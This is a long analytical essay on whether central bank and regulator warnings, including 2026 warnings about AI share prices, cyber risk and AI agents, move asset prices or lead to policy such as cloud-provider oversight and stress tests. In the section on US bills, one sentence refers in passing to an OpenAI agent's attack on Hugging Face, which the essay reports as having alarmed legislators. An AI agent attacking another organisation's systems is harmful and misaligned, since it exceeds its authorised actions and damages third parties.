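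Speeches are harder to study because governors choose when to give them. Born and colleagues found that speeches tended to come after bank shares had fallen and during volatile markets. Shares kept falling afterwards, so a simple before-and-after comparison would suggest that the speeches caused the fall, but the model had predicted a larger one. Pessimistic speeches had no effect on average, while optimistic ones were followed by returns about 2% higher than predicted over 25 days, and 3.6% higher during the crisis.

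These estimates depend a good deal on the analysts' choices. An earlier version of the study, *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* (Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher, 2010), put the average effect of a report over a month at 2%, while the 2011 version put it at "more than 1%".

### Why the Bank of England found nothing

*Have FSRs got news for you?* (Harris, Karadotchev and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same kind of reaction to the Bank of England's reports, using the share prices of 73 UK-listed financial companies and the cost of insuring their debt against default. It found no abnormal returns on average.

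In a blog post of the same title, Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and colleagues (2019) describe how they used the FTSE 250, an index of medium-sized British companies, to predict returns on financial shares. They compared the abnormal returns (actual minus predicted) after each of the 16 reports published between December 2010 and June 2018 with those on randomly chosen days without a report. For 15 of the 16 reports, the abnormal return was within the middle 90% of those on the random days. The exception was July 2016, just after Britain's vote to leave the EU. Chance alone would put one or two reports outside that range.

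The two studies conflict less than they seem to. If British financial shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, the smallest effect that an average over 16 reports can detect is about 0.5%, nearly twice the 0.27% that Born and colleagues measured. Detecting 0.27% would take about 53 reports, or more than 26 years of them, because the Bank publishes two a year.

The samples also differ. In the international study, the effect over 25 days was 2.3% in emerging economies and 0.9% in advanced ones. Investors in London have many other sources of analysis, and the Bank often tells them in advance what it plans to do. In July 2017, for example, it raised the extra capital that banks must hold against UK loans and said it expected to make another increase in November, which it did. Harris and colleagues found that the policies and the tone of the reports were predictable.

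Jbir, in *Does financial stability communication affect financial asset prices?*, found a different pattern for the same central bank. The Bank's announcements between 2013 and 2018 were followed by abnormal returns that were negative on average, but positive before the Brexit vote and negative after it. Sowerbutts and colleagues point out that the vote changed how bank shares moved relative to the rest of the market. A prediction based on the old relationship would produce abnormal returns after 2016 even without any news from the Bank, which may explain part of Jbir's result. Jbir also found that the tone of an announcement mattered only when more of its content than average was about policy decisions. That is plausible, because policy decisions can cost banks money.

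Bank shares may fall after an announcement that makes the financial system safer, so they can be misleading as the only measure of its effect. Bluwstein and Patozi (2024), in *The effects of macroprudential policy announcements on systemic risk*, used price movements in a short window around UK announcements to isolate the part that investors had not expected. Announcements of tighter rules than investors expected reduced systemic risk, as measured from market prices. In *What has macropru ever done for you?*, Bluwstein and Patozi (2025) write that investors often think such rules will make banks less profitable in the near term, but also recognise that the rules make the system safer.

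### Tone over months and years

Some researchers track the tone of reports over years instead of dating each reaction. *Sentiment in Central Banks’ Financial Stability Reports* (Correa, Garud and colleagues, 2021) measures tone with its own dictionary of positive and negative words, because a general-purpose program can misread words that have a special meaning in finance. The paper covers reports from 30 countries between 2005 and 2017. Changes in tone were followed by changes in credit, asset prices and systemic risk, and the tone became more negative just before banking crises began.

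Those results suggest that central banks often notice trouble coming, but they do not prove that the reports changed anything. In their earlier working paper, Correa, Garud and colleagues (2017) found that the reports' tone depended mostly on conditions in the banking sector, so the tone and the later changes could have a common cause.

The authority's power to act on a danger also seems to matter. In *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications*, Londono, Claessens and Correa (2021) found that communication was better at preventing conditions from worsening when the central bank sat on a financial stability committee with other regulators.

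### An experiment on households

In *Toothless tiger with claws?* (2021), Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl avoided confounding from other news by running a randomised experiment. Some people received a central bank's warning about financial stability and others did not, so any systematic difference between the groups came from the warning.

People who received the warning thought a financial crisis was more likely and wanted to hold fewer risky assets. They expected lower returns and thought large losses were more likely, both of which lowered their expected Sharpe ratio, the extra return an investment offers for each unit of risk. For example, an investor who expects shares to earn 6% more than a savings account, with a standard deviation of 20%, expects a ratio of 0.30. If a warning changes those figures to 4% and 25%, the ratio falls to 0.16, making shares much less attractive.

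Beutel and colleagues also found that people who received the warning put a smaller fraction of their savings in riskier banks. This is the best direct evidence that q, the decision rule's term for the chance that a warning triggers a crisis, can be above zero for bank deposits. But moving some savings to a safer bank is also sensible, and a gradual shift gives the riskier bank a reason to improve.

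The experiment could overstate or understate the effect of a real warning. It overstates the effect because everyone in the treated group receives the message, whereas most households never hear of a financial stability report. If a warning reaches one household in 50, its average effect on all households will be a fiftieth of its effect on those who hear it. But the experiment could also understate the effect, because participants do not see their neighbours reading the same warning and so do not overreact to it as people do to public statements in Morris and Shin's model.

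### Greenspan in 1996 and the Fed in 2014

Officials have talked about high share prices before. On the evening of 5 December 1996, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, asked in a speech how anyone could know when "irrational exuberance" had pushed asset prices too high. New York had closed, so Asian markets reacted first, and Tokyo fell by about 3%. The next morning the Dow Jones index of large American companies quickly fell by more than 2%, but it closed only 0.9% lower, and the broader S&P 500 lost 0.6%.

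A daily fall of 0.6% is ordinary for the S&P 500, and the government's monthly jobs report had come out that morning. Greenspan was also talking about the whole market, so there is no broader index whose return an analyst could subtract. The analyst could only compare that day's return with the market's average daily return, which makes the test less sensitive.

The S&P 500 then more than doubled by its peak in March 2000, so investors who sold the morning after the speech missed more than three years of gains. Even at its low in October 2002, after the internet bubble had burst, the index was slightly higher than on the day of the speech.

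The Fed was more specific on 15 July 2014, when it wrote in a report to Congress that the valuations of smaller social media and biotechnology companies appeared "substantially stretched". Biotechnology shares fell by about 2% that day and the S&P 500 by about 0.2%, leaving an abnormal fall of nearly 2%. That is too small to pass a one-day test with the 1.5% standard deviation used above, but it would pass a 30-minute test if most of the fall came within the 30 minutes. Large companies also make up most of the biotechnology index by value, so the index may understate the effect on the smaller companies the Fed described.

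Biotechnology shares rose by more than half over the following year. By February 2016 they had fallen by over a third from their peak, roughly to their level on the day of the remark. Neither the boom nor the slump is much evidence of the warning's effect. Over a year, the threshold for a single event is about 47%, and the boom came close to passing it, although nobody thinks the Fed caused the rise by calling the shares expensive.

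In both cases traders reacted within hours and the boom continued. This is evidence against officials' worry that one sentence will start a crash, and against the hope that one sentence will stop a bubble.

### The FPC's warning of October 2025

The FPC warned about AI share prices on 8 October 2025. The S&P 500 rose 0.6% that day and closed at a record high, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq rose 1.1%. Two days later, President Trump threatened large new tariffs on Chinese goods, and the S&P 500 fell 2.7%.

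The market fell by 2.4% over the three days from 8 to 10 October, after the FPC's warning, but almost certainly because of the tariffs. On the first day alone, it rose. The one-day figure is the better guide to the warning's effect, but it can't show that investors ignored the FPC, because the market might have risen by 1% without the warning.

### Mythos and the leaked meeting

The events of April 2026 are easier to separate because traders learned about Anthropic's model and about officials' alarm on different days.

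| Date in 2026 | What traders learned |
| --- | --- |
| 27 March | Anthropic is testing a powerful new model, according to reports based on an exposed data cache |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and restricts its release |
| 9 April | Bessent and Powell have met the heads of the largest banks about it |
| 10 April | The White House confirms the meeting |

The meeting took place on 7 April, but traders did not yet know about it, so an analyst who used that date would be measuring the reaction to Anthropic's announcement. The announcement was also partly old news, and shares in CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and other cybersecurity companies had already fallen sharply on 27 March, as Kumaresan (2026) reports in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*. The investment firm Vontobel described April's fall in these shares as the third wave of selling.

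US software shares tumbled on the morning of Thursday 9 April. In *US software stocks fall as Anthropic's new AI model revives disruption fears* (2026), Reuters put this down to the model and its threat to traditional software companies. Bloomberg had an updated story about the meeting online at 9.20am New York time on Friday, ten minutes before the market opened. Friday is therefore the best day to look for a reaction to the meeting, and bank shares are the best place. Banks should have fallen relative to the market that day if traders took the meeting as news about the financial system. If traders cared only about the model, most of the reaction should have come earlier, in software and security shares.

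Monthly returns are a poor measure of how markets reacted to the leak. The median American bank returned 6.2% in April, compared with more than 10% for the S&P 500, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence's *US bank stocks follow the broader market higher in April* (2026). If bank shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, that gap of about four points is well below the threshold for statistical significance, which is about 9% over April's 21 trading days. Other events could also have contributed to the gap. Banks were reporting their earnings that month, and the war in Iran had raised fears of inflation, which the investment adviser Goelzer discussed in *Bank Earnings Offer Relief, but Macro Risks Remain* (2026).

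Over the month, the median bank returned 1.7 points less than an index weighted toward the largest banks, which returned 7.9%. That gap is far too small to show that investors punished the small banks that were not invited to the Treasury. Comparing large and small banks on the Friday alone would be a fairer test.

Some officials worry about alarming investors, but investors can also become alarmed on their own. Whatever effect the leak had on bank shares, worries about AI had already had a larger one without it. On 27 February, an index of large American banks fell by 4.9%, its biggest one-day fall since the previous April. Bloomberg's *Bank Shares Walloped by More AI and ‘Cockroach’ Credit Woes* (2026) attributed the fall to fears about AI and about bad loans in private credit.

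The first market reaction to Mythos also did not predict the later one. Investors at first treated Mythos as a threat to security companies, but later decided that it would bring them more customers. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks each gained more than 70% between April and the end of May, according to *Mythos rejuvenated the cybersecurity sector*. An event study of the first day would have missed this change.

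### The August letter and the November sell-off

The FSB published Bailey's letter on Monday 31 August 2026, when the London stock market was closed for a public holiday. British bank shares could not react until Tuesday, by which time their prices would also reflect a day and a half of other news. New York was open, so the letter's effect is easier to isolate in American share prices.

An index could still hide a reaction, because the warning about cyberattacks in Bailey's letter should have raised the shares of companies that sell security software, while his warning about valuations should have lowered those of AI companies. Much of the letter also resembled the Bank of England's July report, so the most likely effect on AI shares is small. An effect below about 0.8% would be undetectable even in a 30-minute window.

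Market reaction was harder to measure in November. The Fed published its *Financial Stability Report* on Friday 13 November, and Warsh set out his scenarios in a speech on Monday the 16th. Shares fell sharply that Monday, with the chip maker Nvidia leading another sell-off in technology companies. Because the speech and the sell-off happened on the same day, they are easy to connect even if the speech had no effect on prices.

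The timing proves very little, because several other things had happened:

- On 10 November, official figures had shown inflation accelerating, and many of Warsh's colleagues responded by signalling support for higher interest rates, as Rugaber reports.
- On the 13th, the same day as the Fed's report, Vice Chair Philip Jefferson said that faster growth from AI could itself lead to higher rates.
- On the 16th, Governor Barr gave his own speech about AI and financial stability, and the Trump administration moved to block China's indirect access to American AI technology.

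Nvidia was also in turmoil for company-specific reasons. Interest rates strongly affect AI share prices because investors expect most of the profits many years from now. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $61 today at an interest rate of 5% and $56 at 6%, a fall of 9%.

If an AI basket had an abnormal return of −5% on the 16th, it would easily pass the one-day test. But the test would show only that something unusual happened that day, not how much of the 5% was due to Warsh, Barr, China policy, inflation or Nvidia.

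Government bond yields might help show why traders sold shares. If they sold because they expected higher interest rates, yields should have risen as shares fell. If they sold because Warsh had made an AI slump seem more likely, yields should have fallen, since investors usually buy government bonds when they expect a slowdown. Minute-by-minute share prices would also show whether the fall began before Warsh spoke, in which case he could not have started it.

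Companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion in value that week and then recovered part of it, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The Bank of England noted that hedge funds amplified the moves by cutting their borrowing. This is another problem for event studies, because the size of a fall then depends on how much investors have borrowed as well as on what the official said.

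The Bank published that assessment on Thursday 26 November. American markets were closed for Thanksgiving, so the New York share prices of the AI companies in its report could not react until Friday.

### When prices do not move

Markets may stay flat after a warning because few people read it. The ECB's full stability review of November 2016 was downloaded 3,121 times, and a special feature on limiting investment funds' borrowing 78 times, according to Andersson (2017) in *Central bank communication and financial stability*. Professional investors could still have learned the main points from news agencies, but few people can have acted on the borrowing feature.

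A small price reaction can also mean that traders already expected the warning. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a report will contain a warning that would lower AI shares by 3%. Prices should fall by about 2.4% before publication. When the warning comes, they fall by only another 0.6%, which is too small to detect even as an average over 16 reports. An event study would miss most of the effect because it happened before publication. If the report came out without the warning, shares would rise by about 2.4%, so the study would measure a larger effect from the omission than from the warning.

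A third possibility is that the warning also reassured people. The Bank of England's July report, for example, paired its warning about share prices with reassurance about UK financial stability, and the effects of the two messages on a bank's share price could cancel out. Volatility is a better measure of this effect. Born and colleagues found that in 60% of cases, share prices were steadier in the 25 trading days after a pessimistic report than in the 25 before it. A pessimistic report can calm a market if investors had feared something worse, or if it resolves a disagreement among them.

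Trading records can help show how investors responded to a warning. If they ignored it, trading should look like any other day's. If they expected it, prices or the cost of insuring against a fall should have moved in the days before. If it reassured them, that cost should drop after publication.

### Looking beyond share prices

Investors can insure against a fall in a share's price by buying an option to sell the share later at a fixed price. Suppose an option to sell a $100 AI share at $90 within three months costs $3 before a warning and $4 afterwards, while the share stays at $100. Traders now see more danger of a steep fall, although they are no more pessimistic about the company on average. This is roughly the effect a regulator intends when warning of a disorderly correction, and a study of share prices alone would miss it.

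Credit default swaps, which insure lenders against a borrower's default, provide a similar measure for banks. In *Words That Move Markets*, Anastasiou, Bratis and colleagues (2026) found that the cost of these swaps for euro area banks responded to the tone of the ECB president's statements, more strongly in turbulent periods than in calm ones. An official's careless phrase about AI may therefore do more harm during a sell-off than in a quiet month.

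Fund flows show whether investors acted on a warning. If households respond as Beutel and colleagues found, some of them should move money out of technology funds over the following weeks. But investors also tend to leave funds after prices fall, so an analyst would have to compare technology funds with others that had lost as much for different reasons.

Investors' borrowing is probably the best thing to watch after a warning about AI share prices. If investors repay some of their loans without selling many shares, prices may hardly change, but fewer of them will have to sell when prices next fall. An event study of prices would show no reaction in this case, even though the warning may have been very successful.

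Cyber warnings should mostly affect banks' spending, over months instead of minutes. The ECB sent its July letter to the large banks it supervises directly, so smaller banks offer a comparison. If large banks' spending on security grew by 15% over the next year and small banks' by 8%, the letter might explain up to seven percentage points of the large banks' growth. It would probably explain less, because large banks had more to spend and some got access to Mythos earlier. The ESRB's warning on the same day concerned banks of every size, so the comparison would miss anything it led all of them to do.

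## Turning a warning into policy, and tracing whether it did

The effects of a warning can also appear outside share prices, in banks' spending or in what the authorities themselves do. Changes in what the authorities do are easier to date than changes in spending, because officials publish their consultations, rules and orders, which anyone can compare with the warning.

### From a data request to a law

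| Step after a warning | What it asks of firms | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data request | Answer questions | The British survey of how financial firms use AI |
| Exercise | Rehearse a crisis | A frontier AI scenario in the Bank of England's 2027 resilience test |
| Supervisory guidance | Meet an expectation, or justify falling short | The ECB's July letter to large banks |
| Binding rule or order | Comply or face a penalty | British oversight of large cloud companies |
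| Request for new powers | Nothing yet | The Mills review's advice to the FCA |
| Legislation | Whatever the law says | Three frontier AI proposals in the US Congress |

Officials need not take these steps in order. The ECB, for example, went straight to guidance with a deadline. A data request commits the authority to very little, but it can show how far off a danger is. In October, the Bank of England and the FCA published their survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Business Quarter reports that 80% of firms answering the full survey used AI agents to support decisions that people still controlled, and 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions. Only 2% had given agents broad autonomy.

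### How to trace a warning's influence

The simplest evidence that a warning influenced policy is a citation in a later document, which shows that the drafters had at least read the warning. But authorities often cite themselves out of habit. In July 2026 the Bank of England's FPC wrote that it "strongly endorses" the May statement on frontier AI, which the Bank had helped to write. A missing citation also proves little, because officials may have heard the same concern in a meeting.

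A changed timetable, such as the ECB's postponed IT questionnaire, is better evidence, since moving a deadline imposes a burden on someone. British regulators did less in December, when they urged banks and insurers to plan for the possibility that advances in AI would weaken their encryption. According to Business Quarter's *Regulators urge banks to prepare for encryption risks* (2026), they did not change the deadlines for adopting quantum-resistant encryption.

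The hardest thing to establish is whether the policy would have happened anyway. Suppose a measure had an 85% chance of being adopted this year before anyone gave the warning. Even if the warning made adoption certain, it added only 15 percentage points. Plans that predate the warning help estimate the original chance, as do similar decisions in places where nobody had given the warning.

The warning and the policy may also have a common source. On 30 June 2026 Sarah Breeden asked whether important financial firms should be able to rebuild their core systems from "bare metal". The same phrase appears in the Bank of England's report of 7 July and in Andrew Bailey's August letter to the G20. The speech and the report probably drew on the same staff work, because the Bank finalised the sections of the report on 26 June, four days before she spoke. Bailey leads both the Bank and the FSB. The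 order of publication is therefore weak evidence that the idea spread from her speech to the report and then to an international body.

### Breeden's question about kill switches

In that speech, *Agents of change*, given at an ECB conference in Portugal, Breeden (2026) also raised the possibility of stopping AI trading across a whole market. She said the Bank's simulation work could explore whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She was describing a research question, but Seers listed the idea among "measures under consideration", which sounds closer to a proposal. Seers also noted that the Bank had insisted for years that its existing frameworks were enough.

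A circuit breaker pauses trading for everyone after a large price move. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7% before mid-afternoon. A kill switch cancels the orders of one firm or one program. British rules already require firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, so the new idea in Breeden's question was a switch for the whole market.

Such a switch could backfire. Suppose that in a falling market investors want to sell £100 million of shares and buy £50 million, and AI agents account for £60 million of the selling and £40 million of the buying. If the authorities stop only the agents, £40 million of selling remains against £10 million of buying. The share of sell orders that buyers can match falls from half to a quarter. Pausing all trading avoids this problem, but traders who expect a pause may rush to sell first. To stop only the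 agents, the authorities would also need to know which orders came from them.

The simulation work that Breeden mentioned is called Project Logos. The Bank runs it with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own. AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market, and researchers look for the design features that make them trade alike. In a letter published in April, the Bank had told Parliament that it was testing for this kind of herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026), so the research began before the speech.

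In November the FPC judged that firms still made only limited use of agents in functions that matter to the whole system. It wanted safeguards to develop as firms gave agents more authority, and the Bank was still using Logos to study the danger. Doing the research before writing a rule is reasonable when so few firms grant agents broad autonomy. But it would be easier to hold the FPC accountable if it said how much agent trading it would accept without a safeguard.

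### The Mills review

On 6 July, less than a week after Breeden's speech, the FCA published a review of AI in retail finance by Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors. JD Supra's *FCA Studying Impact of AI On Financial Services* explains that the review did not cover wholesale markets, where professional traders deal with each other. This makes it hard to read the review as a response to Breeden, although both dealt with AI agents.

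The warnings of spring 2026 did not prompt Mills's work either. He started in late 2025, and the FCA took comments from 26 January to 24 February, according to the FCA's *AI and the future of retail financial services* (2026). Anthropic did not announce Mythos until April. The new models may still have affected his conclusions, since he wrote that "the ground shifted as we worked".

Mills (2026) concluded in *The Mills Review* that the existing rules remained sound. The firms and others who responded asked the FCA to explain how the rules apply to AI, not to replace them. That finding deserves some caution, because firms rarely ask for rules that would cost them money and because Mills was judging an approach he had helped to build. He wrote that he was proud of his part in the FCA's Consumer Duty.

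Mills's most urgent recommendation concerned the regulatory perimeter, the boundary between activities that need the FCA's permission and those that do not. The review's research found that about 26% of people trusted general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, although few realised they would have no formal route to compensation if the advice was bad. A bank that gives the same advice needs permission and must answer complaints. He advised the FCA to finish a review of the perimeter within three to six months, by early January 2027. The FCA could then change its guidance, ask the government to move the boundary, or leave things as they are.

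He also suggested that the FCA consider asking for wider powers over technology suppliers and digital markets, and that the authorities agree in advance who does what if an AI failure hits many firms at once. But he warned that the speed of AI development did not mean the FCA or anyone else should "rush to write rules".

The FCA's board and executives make the decisions. In its response, the FCA welcomed Mills's work and called its own principles-based approach "critical" to keeping pace with change. This endorsed the part of the review that required the least of the FCA. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that on 2 September the FCA published what firms had told it about frontier AI and cyber resilience, without adding rules, guidance or expectations. Whether the FCA completes the perimeter review on time will be a better measure of Mills's influence.

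### Cloud companies under financial oversight

British regulators gained a more forceful tool in July, when the Treasury named four cloud companies as "critical third parties", suppliers whose failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. The dates seem to show a warning producing immediate action:

- On 7 July the FPC published its report, which stressed the importance of putting the critical third party regime into operation.
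- On 8 July the Treasury adopted the regulations naming the companies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *HM Treasury adopted regulations designating 4 cloud service providers*.
- On 13 July the Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA began to oversee the British or European arms of Amazon's, Google's, Microsoft's and Oracle's cloud businesses.

The plan was much older, as Parliament had created the power in 2023. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* explains that the detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but applied to no company until the Treasury named one. On 4 November 2025, five months before Mythos, the then City minister Lucy Rigby told the House of Commons Treasury Committee that she expected the first designation within a year, according to Law360's *UK to designate cloud giants as 'critical third parties'* (2025).

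European Union regulators named 19 critical technology providers in November 2025, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025). This was before the frontier AI warnings of 2026, so concern about cloud companies was enough to produce the policy. The British Treasury also cited concentration as its reason, having found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four providers, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'*.

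The warnings may have sped up the process in its last few weeks, but the Treasury Committee is more likely to have influenced the outcome, because it had pressed ministers on the delay since autumn 2025.

In November the Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) describes these five as the second group in a rolling programme. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine designated firms. Google and Microsoft do develop AI models, but the regulators oversee only the specific services that matter to the financial system. The regime lets regulators ask whether a cloud service would recover from an attack, but not decide when a company may release a new model.

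### What the FPC's reports led to

The most visible follow-up was on cyber risk. In July the FPC pointed to an upcoming consultation on how firms manage cyber risk, which UK Finance called the report's main forward-looking commitment. The Bank also promised to include AI scenarios in its tests of the financial system and said its staff were studying AI agents in trading and payments.

By the end of November the Bank, the PRA and the FCA had opened the consultation, which runs until 26 February 2027. The proposed guidance explains how existing requirements apply to cyber risk and adds no rules, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that the authorities published separate, also non-binding, practices for dealing with AI's effect on patching.

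The tests are a clearer sign of change. The Bank will include a frontier AI scenario in its 2027 cyber and operational resilience stress test, which examines how firms would restore services after an attack. It also planned an exercise for December 2026 in which the authorities would practise coordinating their response to several AI-related incidents at once. In July it launched a forum where firms with access to advanced models could share what they learned with regulators and the National Cyber Security Centre.

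Not all of this was due to the FPC's July report, since the Bank had already planned the cyber consultation and had told Parliament in April that it was working on AI scenarios. But the frontier AI scenario is new, it targets the danger described in the warnings, and the Bank has set a date for it. It is the best British example of policy developing alongside warnings, although the same institution issued the warnings and runs the test.

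The FPC did less about AI debt. In July it kept the countercyclical capital buffer, the extra capital banks must hold against their UK loans, at its neutral rate of 2%. In November it planned to lower some of its minimum capital requirements while warning that AI financing, energy prices and government debt could cause trouble together (Financial News, *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors*, 2026). It kept its 13% benchmark for major banks' capital.

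A higher buffer would have been a clumsy response. It applies to British loans, whatever they finance, so a bank would have to hold more capital against a mortgage in Leeds because of borrowing for data centres in Texas. But capital absorbs losses from any source, and a committee that expects several shocks at once needs a good reason to reduce it. The FPC's reason was that banks should find it easier to use their capital in a crisis. That may be right, but its AI warnings did not make the requirements stricter.

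### Gensler's warning and a rule about something else

The United States tried a binding rule much earlier. Gary Gensler, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2021 to January 2025, had been writing about the danger before he took office. In a speech on 17 July 2023, he said AI could make finance more fragile if many firms made similar decisions because they relied on the same underlying model or data. That October, he told the Financial Times that without intervention it was "nearly unavoidable" that AI would cause a financial crisis within about a decade.

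On 26 July 2023, nine days after the speech, the SEC proposed a rule on brokers' and investment advisers' use of predictive data analytics. The proposal was about conflicts of interest, although its timing and the chairman's involvement suggest that the warning led directly to it. For example, a trading app's software might learn that flashing messages make customers trade more, which earns the broker money. The broker would have had to find such conflicts and eliminate or neutralise any that put its interests ahead of its customers'. Telling customers about them would not have been enough.

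If two honest brokers use the same AI model, both could advise their customers to sell the same shares on the same morning, and the price could collapse. Neither broker would have put its own interests first, so both could have complied with the rule and still contributed to the crisis that Gensler feared. He recognised this difficulty, pointing out that most financial regulation deals with firms one at a time.

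The proposal also covered too much. Its definition of the technology included almost any analytical method that predicts or guides investors' behaviour. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner who voted against the proposal, objected that the definition could include spreadsheets.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025 under a new chairman, Paul Atkins, along with 13 others from Gensler's tenure. Because it withdrew so many at once after a change of administration, the withdrawal is weak evidence that the SEC had weighed this rule on its merits. The withdrawal also barely weakened protection against herding, because the rule would have added little.

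### Agents outside American bank guidance

Federal banking agencies left AI agents out of their 2026 guidance while senior officials, including Michelle Bowman and Michael Barr, were warning about AI. The agencies answer to some of these officials, so a lack of communication is unlikely to explain the exclusion.

Guidance for AI agents is hard to write. Supervisors usually expect a bank to test a model before using it and to check its results afterwards. A model that scores loan applications takes in similar information every day, so its past results help predict future ones. An agent chooses its own steps and may deal with other firms' agents, so it can end up in situations that no test covered. If supervisors prescribe a method too soon, banks may spend years following it after it stops being useful.

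Banks that use AI agents must still operate safely, but they don't know in advance how examiners will judge them. Cautious banks may therefore avoid even harmless uses while bolder ones go ahead, which is roughly the opposite of what a supervisor wants. FINRA had taken a middle course in December 2025 by listing its concerns about brokers' AI agents without making new rules. In September, state attorneys general thought this gap in guidance was serious enough to raise with Congress.

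### The bills in Congress

Congress could give an American authority powers over AI models that financial regulators lack. By early December 2026, its members had made three major proposals: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones.

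If a bill's findings, where sponsors often set out their reasons, cited FSOC or the Federal Reserve, that would be good evidence that financial warnings had contributed. The main provisions do not establish that link, because they cover dangerous models in general and the sponsors chose the Commerce Department over the Treasury. The financial warnings may have won the proposals some support, but so may incidents such as the OpenAI agent's attack on Hugging Face, which would have worried legislators with no interest in banking.

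### After the letter to the G20

Financial regulators cannot order the safe release of AI models, so Bailey wrote to G20 finance ministers in August to ask for their governments' support. The ministers usually could not order it either, and would have had to persuade those governments.

The FSB has since produced 12 practices for the responsible adoption of AI, on subjects such as management oversight, testing and handling incidents. But according to Breeden's speech, it opened the consultation on them on 10 June, more than 11 weeks before the letter. The practices also cover financial firms that use AI, not the companies that release models. On 17 June, the leaders of the G7, a smaller group of rich economies, asked their finance ministers and central bankers to discuss AI's risks further, so that request cannot be a result of the August letter either.

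Bailey addressed his letter to Scott Bessent, among others. In October, Bessent said that the United States would propose an incident warning system with China. This system would help governments respond when a model causes trouble, but it would not make the model's release any safer. Relations between the two countries explain the proposal at least as well as Bailey's letter does. Bailey repeated his warning about AI that month but gave no evidence that any government had acted on it.

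Bailey's requests to the financial industry are easier to connect to later work, because regulators have authority over the industry. Regulation Tomorrow notes that he stressed the resilience of critical technology providers. The British Treasury named five more such providers in November, although its rolling programme had begun before he wrote.

### Do warnings take the place of action?

Critics argue that a warning lets officials look vigilant without upsetting anyone, and that officials can point to it later if a crisis comes. The Treasury Committee made a version of this argument when it complained about "wait-and-see" regulation. Officials reply that early rules can misfire, or that they lack the powers they would need.

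Critics' strongest case is the oversight of cloud companies. The British rules were ready 18 months before the Treasury named any company, and the danger of relying on a few suppliers was already well known. Neither of the officials' replies excuses the delay.

The SEC's proposal supports the argument for waiting, because it was broad enough to cover spreadsheets but still missed the danger of herding. But a narrower rule might have worked. For instance, the SEC could have begun by asking firms which models they relied on, to learn whether many of them used the same one. A market-wide kill switch is a stronger example of a rule that should wait, because it might remove buyers when the market most needs them.

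Supervisors of American banks could have published non-binding guidance on AI agents and revised it as they learned more, so the risk of an early mistake does not justify leaving agents out altogether.

Regulators do lack powers over model release, but an official can be more specific than Bailey was. Mills named the legal regimes under which the FCA might seek more authority, so a minister could accept or refuse, whereas governments can agree to support "safe release" without changing anything.

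British cyber policy falls between the two arguments. The authorities have done much more than talk: they have written guidance, arranged exercises and shared information. But the FCA's published version of the May statement included a note that it was "not intended to introduce new expectations", and the later publications made similar disclaimers. A bank's board might conclude that the bank is already doing enough. The 2027 stress test could correct that impression, provided supervisors make any bank that fails to recover in time fix its systems by a set date.
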